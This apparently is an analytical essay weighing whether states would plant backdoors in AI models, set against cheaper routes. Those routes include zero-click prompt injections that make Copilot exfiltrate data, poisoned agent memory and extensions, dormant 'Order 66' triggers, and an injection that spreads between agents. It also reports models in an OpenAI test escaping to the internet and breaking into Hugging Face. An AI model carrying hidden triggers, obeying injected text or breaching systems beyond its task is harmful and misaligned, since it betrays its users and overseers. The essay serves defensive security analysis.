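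The agents did leave clues. The operators' internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses and Taiwan doesn't (Taipei Times, 2026). Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that these messages came from a 160-megabyte archive that Dream recovered, and that the targets matched China's known interests in Taiwan. But the attribution rests on Dream's analysis alone, as Tenable points out, and language is one of the easier clues to fake.

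Investigators are less likely to catch an attack when they can't see how the model is being used, as an earlier Chinese campaign illustrates. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) says that Anthropic caught them only because they were using its platform, which its staff monitor for abuse.

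AI can also disguise hackers who do most of the work themselves. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes a group called SilkParasite that spied on Central Asian governments with seven families of malware. Two share a design but are written in different programming languages, and the security firm Bitdefender suspects the group had AI write both from one specification. Investigators often link attacks by their shared code, and Uren expects making those links to get much harder.

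Human operators still make traceable mistakes and need infrastructure. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese contractor group had used to scan and reach its targets. According to Lee, the group had been active since 2018 and worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security.

If Lee is right, the change favours a state that runs its own copy of a model, whether stolen or open-weight, over one that tampers with a model on an American company's monitored servers.

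### Crypto AG: decades of suspicion, and customers kept buying

In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines for governments. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that the agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages, and that more than 120 countries bought the machines. At its peak, the operation accounted for at least 40% of the messages that the American NSA decrypted by machine and about 90% of the BND's reports on foreign diplomacy.

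Crypto AG's customers had reasons to worry long before the operation ended. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a company salesman who didn't know that the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. After the publicity, several countries suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran soon started buying again. The BND sold its share around 1993, partly because it feared exposure. The CIA stayed until about 2018, and the full story came out in 2020, in *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) and in reports by German and Swiss broadcasters.

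So a state can keep a widely used product compromised for decades even when its victims suspect it, as long as they have no proof and find it inconvenient to switch. The consequences of discovery were also modest. Switzerland held a parliamentary inquiry, but the United States and Germany, whose operation had already ended, faced little visible retaliation. The agencies missed the two targets they would most have wanted, the Soviet Union and China, because neither had ever trusted the company enough to buy from it.

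A backdoored AI model would probably be harder to keep secret for as long as Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines. Those machines produced codes that were weaker than they looked, and the agencies intercepted the messages and read them elsewhere, so nothing odd happened on the customer's desk. A model that runs a command or writes a flaw into code has to act on the victim's system, where a programmer may see it. The agencies also owned Crypto AG and could fix mistakes in the next machine. A state would have that advantage only over its own country's AI developers.

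### Juniper: someone else changed the lock

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a way of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had helped to design. The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number that links them. With that number and a short stretch of the generator's output, an eavesdropper can predict what it will produce next and so work out the keys that protect people's messages.

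The American company Juniper Networks began using Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own Q. Juniper said a second generator made this safe, but Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that a bug made the software skip it. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced Q. Whoever chose the new Q could then decrypt traffic that customers, including US government agencies, sent through the firewalls. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a Chinese hacking group.

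Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew the secret number for Juniper's original Q. But Juniper's product already contained a weakness, so the intruder didn't have to design or install one and only needed to change Q.

A backdoored model is in one respect more exposed to this than Dual_EC was. The Dual_EC backdoor was useless to anyone without the secret number, even if they knew exactly how it worked, whereas an ordinary trigger works for anyone who learns it. A rival agency could get the trigger from a defector or from a scan of an open-weight model. If the trigger is some natural feature of the victim's work, the rival doesn't even need to learn it, and can look for the flaws the model has introduced.

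An attacker may be able to make a backdoor harder for others to use. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, in principle, an attacker could give a simple classifier a backdoor that other people can't copy even after seeing it in use. Each trigger needs a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. Nobody appears to have planted anything like this in a large language model by poisoning its data.

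A rival would need access to the developer's training process to take over a backdoor as the intruder did at Juniper. It might then train the model to respond to a new phrase. This is harder than replacing one number in a program, because further training can have side effects, but it could still be easier than planting the behaviour from scratch.

A state's allies can exploit its backdoor, as can its enemies. Maximator, an alliance of Danish, Dutch, French, German and Swedish intelligence agencies, also exploited the rigged Crypto AG machines. The state may not mind sharing a backdoor with allies, but every agency that knows about it could leak the secret.

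### What would the state lose?

If the backdoor were discovered, the state would lose it and probably also the access it had used to plant it. Suppose a state has spies inside a developer whose ordinary reports are worth 30 units over the next few years. It could use them to plant a backdoor with a 20% chance of working, but doing so carries a 30% chance that an investigation will expose them before they send any more reports. The expected loss is 9 units, so even without counting retaliation, a working backdoor has to be worth at least 45 units to justify the risk.

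If the backdoor were discovered, other developers would probably check their staff more carefully, tighten control over their training data and limit access to their weights. A state caught tampering with one company's model could therefore find it harder to steal another's. The intelligence services of its rivals and allies would face the same obstacles.

Discovering a backdoor, unlike discovering a theft, would leave the victim unsure which of the model's past work to trust. Engineers can at least rewrite suspect code, as they do in the 2028 scenario. But if a government had been using the model for intelligence analysis or policy advice, officials would have to work out which judgments the model had influenced and what they had done as a result.

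A state at war might welcome this confusion. After using the backdoor, it could even want the victim to discover it and shut down systems that were working properly. In peacetime, the same confusion would give the victim a strong reason to retaliate.

The worst discovery for the state may be one it doesn't hear about. Maschmeyer recommends that defenders deceive and monitor intruders as well as trying to keep them out. A developer that found a trigger could block its effects, leave the model apparently unchanged and watch for anyone who used the trigger. The state would then reveal its accounts and targets while believing the operation was going well.

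### Would a victim resent tampering more than theft?

Governments usually expect other governments to spy on them. After Chinese hackers took the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that one had to "kind of salute" them. The United States responded more harshly to the SolarWinds operation, which was also espionage. In April 2021 it expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly over SolarWinds and partly over election interference. Officials objected both to the spying and to the number of organisations the altered software had reached.

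Those cases suggest that a backdoor in a widely used model would cause more anger than a stolen copy. People would learn that a foreign government had tampered with something they used every day. They might also reasonably fear that the government could have done more than spy, since a hidden foothold in a power company looks much the same whether the intruder plans to read the company's email or shut off the power.

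Copying a model has so far mostly led to talk of economic penalties, and nobody seems to think distillation calls for a military response. An article in Just Security proposes that the United States respond to Chinese distillation in phases, using existing legal powers, including those of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, rank the steps a state might take against a rival's AI project by severity, and put stealing its weights at the same level as covertly sabotaging its training. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the proposal, explains that if one country is about to gain a decisive lead, stealing its model removes much of that lead, which is also what a saboteur wants. This ranking makes sense for a model that could decide a contest between great powers, but tampering looks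 considerably worse than theft when the model is an ordinary coding agent used at thousands of banks and hospitals.

### Can a state deter its rivals by threatening sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, by threatening sabotage. If only one country had such a system, it might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would rather disable the project than let it finish. They could start with covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the weights or training data, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every country knows this, none has much reason to try. This form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

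Wildeford and Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and a country could build its system in secret. Sabotage might also fail, or provoke a war. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which would make China think carefully before attacking an American AI project.

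Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state disables a dangerous project before it finishes, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The victim doesn't have to know who did it, since the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter. Research that Vićić and colleagues discuss gives this some support. In a model by Joseph, a state changes its behaviour after noticing that attacks always follow certain actions, even though it can't tell which of several rivals is responsible.

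Critics also say the threat may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack will be left. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, concludes that the current proposal is unlikely to be effective or stable. MIRI argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond when someone crosses it.

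A backdoor is badly suited to making such a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a state that reveals a particular backdoor tells the developer where to look. If it speaks only in general terms, the developer may not believe it. It could prove its ability by setting off one backdoor and hope that others survive, but the developer would then search all its models. Threatening a data centre's power supply is more practical, because the developer can't quickly move the data centre. A backdoor in a model already on sale also doesn't by itself stop the developer from training a better one.

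A state might do better to bluff, letting a rival believe that it had tampered with an important model. The rival would have to search for a backdoor that didn't exist, and no current test could prove that the model was clean. The bluff would cost far less than a real operation and leave no trigger or payload to find. But the rival might retaliate anyway, and its search could expose any real backdoor the state had planted in that model.

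## Would spying on the lab or attacking applications cost less?

A state has other cheaper substitutes for a backdoor besides bluffing, so a backdoor is worth only what it adds to them. Without altering any model, a state might steal a ministry's data, break into a bank's software or change what chatbots tell people. People have recently done or attempted something like each of these.

### Stealing data through an AI assistant

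Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot read their users' email and files to answer questions about them, and some of that email comes from strangers. A stranger can therefore hide instructions in a message, a kind of prompt injection that works even on a model nobody has tampered with.

In early December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three such flaws that the security company Cato Networks had found in Copilot. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot might send confidential data out of the organisation. Cato told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft fixed one in September and the other two in November, all on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.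 Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

Researchers keep finding flaws like these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the same team had disclosed one called EchoLeak in June 2025, which they considered the first AI flaw to leak data without any action by the victim. Another firm found an attack that required the victim to click a link, but could then extract details from past Copilot conversations even after the victim had closed the chat (Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes a flaw that put emails, files and one-time login codes at risk. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes another, from August 2026, that also let attackers poison the assistant's memory.

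Willison explains why this keeps happening in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. A system is at risk whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. An assistant without those features wouldn't be much use, so the vendor instead blocks particular ways of sending data out, and the next feature may add another.

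Researchers found these flaws, so they are evidence that an attack was possible but not that any state carried one out. Still, a state that wanted a ministry's email would surely try sending the ministry a malicious message before trying to influence a training run.

### Compromised packages and extensions

Attackers can also get in through the software around a model. Programmers build on free packages that other people maintain, and many now add extensions to their AI agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka, collects several recent cases.

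In July 2025, an official release of Amazon's coding assistant included an attacker's instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. The instruction never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error, and Amazon issued a clean version. The following month, malware in the Nx programming tools tried to use AI assistants already on victims' computers to look for sensitive files. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 got into 796 packages that together had more than 20 million downloads a week. It stole passwords and other credentials, and could destroy a user's files if it failed to steal or spread. In a related attack in May 2026, malware affected about 323 packages and hid in the settings of coding agents so that it ran again whenever the programmer started work.

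Matsuoka doesn't attribute these attacks to states, but a state could presumably do at least as well. The attacks' reach is comparable to what a backdoored coding model might achieve, and the attackers didn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

They were also fairly easy to find, because security companies can read the code in malicious packages and in many agent extensions. One study that Matsuoka cites examined 98,380 public "skills" for AI agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor had made more than half of those. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

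### What the "Order 66" analysis says about memory, tools and weights

Matsuoka names the main scenario after an order in *Star Wars* that turns an army with hidden implants against its own commanders. In the AI version, a large number of agents carry the same dormant rule, and a later message activates it. The rule can be in the model's weights, but it can also be somewhere much easier to reach:

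| Where the hidden instruction is | How long it lasts | How defenders remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | As long as people use that model | Replace the model and anything derived from it |
| The agent's memory or reference documents | Until someone clears or rebuilds them | Rebuild them from records of known origin |
| Tools, extensions and settings | Often through restarts | Reinstall them and change any exposed passwords |
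| A single email or web page | Usually one conversation | Clear the conversation and isolate the message |

Poisoning an agent's memory takes far less effort than poisoning a training run. In AgentPoison, researchers altered less than 0.1% of an agent's stored records and could then trigger the behaviour they wanted more than 80% of the time on average. The agents did their normal work almost as well as before. Another experiment achieved success rates of up to 85.9% with three false records. The backdoors that Zhan and colleagues put in agents' weights mostly had much lower success rates after clean training, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

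A state can plant something now and use it later without changing the weights. The defender's usual checks may not help, because a scan of the model will find nothing wrong.

The drawback of poisoning one official's assistant is that it affects only that official, unless many agents share the memory or the poison spreads between them. Researchers tested this kind of spread in an isolated copy of the agent framework OpenClaw. A single message could take lasting control of one agent and pass to others, and it succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they couldn't change their own settings, stopped the attack completely. A backdoor in the weights doesn't have to spread between agents, because the developer delivers it to every user.

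As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole scenario by any of these routes. Each step has worked in experiments, but Matsuoka warns against treating that as evidence that the full attack would work.

### Why plant a flaw if AI can find one?

In the 2028 scenario, Chinese intelligence tampers with a coding model because finding flaws in each target's software takes too much work. AI has already made that work much faster. Anthropic said in April 2026 that an early version of Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on known Firefox flaws, it built a working attack 181 times, while an older Claude model had managed two in several hundred attempts.

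Models have also found flaws outside controlled tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Matsuoka reports that they took about 17,600 actions over five days, with nobody directing the individual steps. A state that set out to do this could probably get further, since OpenAI hadn't intended any of it.

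Whether a planted flaw is still worth having depends on how well defenders use the same tools. Suppose a bank's program contains 20 accidental flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and a state has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The state has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). A planted flaw that it could always locate would raise its chance of getting in by only 12 percentage points.

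Now suppose the bank uses AI to repair 18 of the 20. The state's chance without a backdoor falls to 19%, which makes a planted flaw look much more attractive. But the bank's search may catch that one too:

| What the bank does | Chance of getting in without a backdoor | Chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing | 88% | 100% |
| Repairs 18 flaws, with a 90% chance of catching the planted one | 19% | 27% |
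| Repairs 18 flaws, with a 50% chance of catching the planted one | 19% | 60% |

The backdoor makes a large difference only in the last row, where the planted flaw is much harder to find than the accidental ones. A capable coding model might be able to write flaws like that, but it would have to hide them from the bank's future models as well as its current ones, because the bank can search its old code again whenever a better model comes out.

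A planted flaw is more useful in private code than in public software. A state can search public software for existing flaws, but it usually can't read the programs that a bank or defence contractor writes for its own use. A flaw that a model planted there would be useful if the state could find it from the outside.

### Volt Typhoon: preparing for war without a model

China appears to have used ordinary hacking to prepare to disrupt American infrastructure. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies thought the hackers were there to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because their behaviour didn't fit typical spying. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

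Few backdoors in a closed model would last that long, since developers usually retire a model within two years. A hacker inside a water company's network also knows which company they have broken into, can study its equipment and can check now and then that the access still works. A backdoored model could do harm only if it were used in the right place, and few water companies are likely to let a language model run their pumps.

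Volt Typhoon had to break into each organisation separately, which must have taken a lot of work, but separate break-ins also protect the attacker. Suppose China has footholds in 100 utilities and each has a 30% chance of being discovered in a given year. It can expect to have about 70 left at the end of the year. If it instead reaches all 100 through one backdoored model, and the backdoor has the same chance of discovery, it has a 30% chance of losing them all at once. The average number of utilities it keeps is the same either way, but a government planning to act on a particular day would probably prefer the separate footholds.

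The comparison makes the footholds look slightly better than they are, because finding one can help defenders find the rest. After a public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned in 2023 that the hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days, other utilities had good reason to check theirs. The FBI also removed the group's malware from hundreds of small routers that the hackers had used to disguise their traffic. Even so, the American government has had to deal with the problem network by network, and can't be sure that it has found every intrusion.

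### Influencing what chatbots say

A state that wants to influence public opinion can simply publish a lot. Russia's Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts, which must be far cheaper than getting people inside an AI developer. Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots.

In 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues studied 416 answers from four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

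The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in roughly a tenth of their answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, but in about a quarter of their answers to the most loaded ones. This suggests that someone asking an ordinary question is less likely to get Russian propaganda than NewsGuard's headline figure implies.

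Chatbots find the network's sites mainly through web search, so the developer can respond by excluding those sites. A bias in the weights could affect even subjects with plenty of good sources, and it would be present even when the chatbot didn't search. For most propaganda, though, this advantage hardly justifies an intelligence operation.

### Recruiting people and stealing documents

A backdoor is a poor way to learn how a developer builds its models when an employee can read the documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the systems that connect and manage them in its data centres. Ding was also working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage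 and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The two thousand pages Ding took are a tiny amount of data compared with a frontier model's weights, so limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him. The pages may also have been more useful to a Chinese company than a model would have been, because knowledge about chips and data centres helps with every model the company trains afterwards.

Listening can be cheaper still. In October, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee. Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the employee hid a recorder behind a television in the executive conference room, where people regularly discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments.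 Leavy's *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (2026) reports that the device was a development board that cost $14.

The charge is illegal interception, which doesn't require prosecutors to prove that a government was involved, and the engineer is presumed innocent. But prosecutors also allege contact with the Saudi royal family, and say a Saudi military official bought the tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). If the allegations are true, the operation was very cheap but not very good, because OpenAI's staff found the recorder about two days after its installation.

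Russia allegedly used cruder methods, which suggests it thought it could learn something useful without a sophisticated AI backdoor. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, describes a man whom the FBI says the Russian government recruited, directed and paid. He is accused of compiling files on employees of a defence technology company, thought to be Palantir, and on their families, and of following one woman for nearly 30 miles. He also photographed laptop screens at cafés near the company's offices.

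AI companies have responded by hiring people who know how spies work. Constantin reported in November 2026 that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

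Better staff vetting will make spying harder, but it should hinder backdoors at least as much, since the most reliable way to plant one is through an insider.

### What would a backdoor still add?

A vendor can patch any one flaw in an application, whereas a backdoor stays in the model, but an attacker who loses one flaw can look for another. Microsoft took between one and three and a half months to close the ReLeak flaws after Cato reported them, and they would have lasted longer if Cato hadn't found them. If a team of hackers loses each flaw after three months and needs two more months to find the next, it has access 60% of the time. In the earlier example, an insider's backdoor had only a 20% chance of ever working against one chosen target.

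The cheaper methods don't always reach fewer people, either. A spy or a bug affects one company, and an attacker has to get a prompt injection in front of each victim's assistant. But the Shai-Hulud attack reached a large number of programmers. The SolarWinds attack also reached many people, and the XZ Utils attack nearly did.

The argument that a backdoor leaves less recognizable evidence is stronger. A malicious email may still be in the victim's inbox when investigators arrive, and a malicious package contains code they can read. A victim who fixes a flaw in code written by a backdoored model may take it for an ordinary mistake, and the state could then get in again through the next flaw the model writes.

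A backdoor can also work where an attacker can't deliver a message. On a top-secret network that receives no outside email, prompt injection would need an insider, but a backdoor would arrive with the model, and the user's own work could trigger it.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how organisations protect their agents. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. A filter that checks incoming email, for example, won't reveal a backdoor in the weights. But an organisation can limit the damage without detecting the backdoor. Matsuoka recommends having separate software check every action an agent proposes and block whatever the agent isn't allowed to do. If the agent isn't allowed to send data to unknown addresses, the software would block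 the attempt whether an email or a backdoor in the weights triggered it.

These limits make agents less useful. CaMeL, a system built on this principle, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test, and many companies will be tempted to give their agents more freedom than it allows. Limits on actions also don't prevent bad advice, because the application needs the model to give advice. A backdoor that changes a model's judgement would therefore be the hardest for an application's defences to stop, but it is also one of the hardest to plant reliably.

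The table compares the cheaper means with what a backdoor might add for each aim.

| Aim | Cheaper means | Main weakness of those means | What a backdoor might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal users' data | Prompt injection | Vendors fix the flaws, and the attacker must get text to the assistant | Access that survives some fixes, if the data still has a way out |
| Take control of agents | Poisoned memory, packages or extensions | Defenders can inspect and rebuild them | The same hidden behaviour for every user of the model |
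| Break into software | AI that finds existing flaws | Defenders can find and repair them too | Flaws in private code that the state can't search |
| Disrupt services in a war | Footholds like Volt Typhoon's | Each takes separate work | Many targets at once, though one discovery could lose them all |
| Influence public opinion | Mass publishing | It works poorly where good sources exist | Bias that doesn't depend on web searches |
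| Learn a developer's methods | Recruiting staff, stealing documents or bugging rooms | Vetting and monitoring catch some spies | Very little |
| Copy a model's abilities | Distillation | The developer controls what customers see | Nothing |
| Corrupt work on an isolated network | Recruiting someone who works there | Such people are few and closely watched | A way in without anyone on site |
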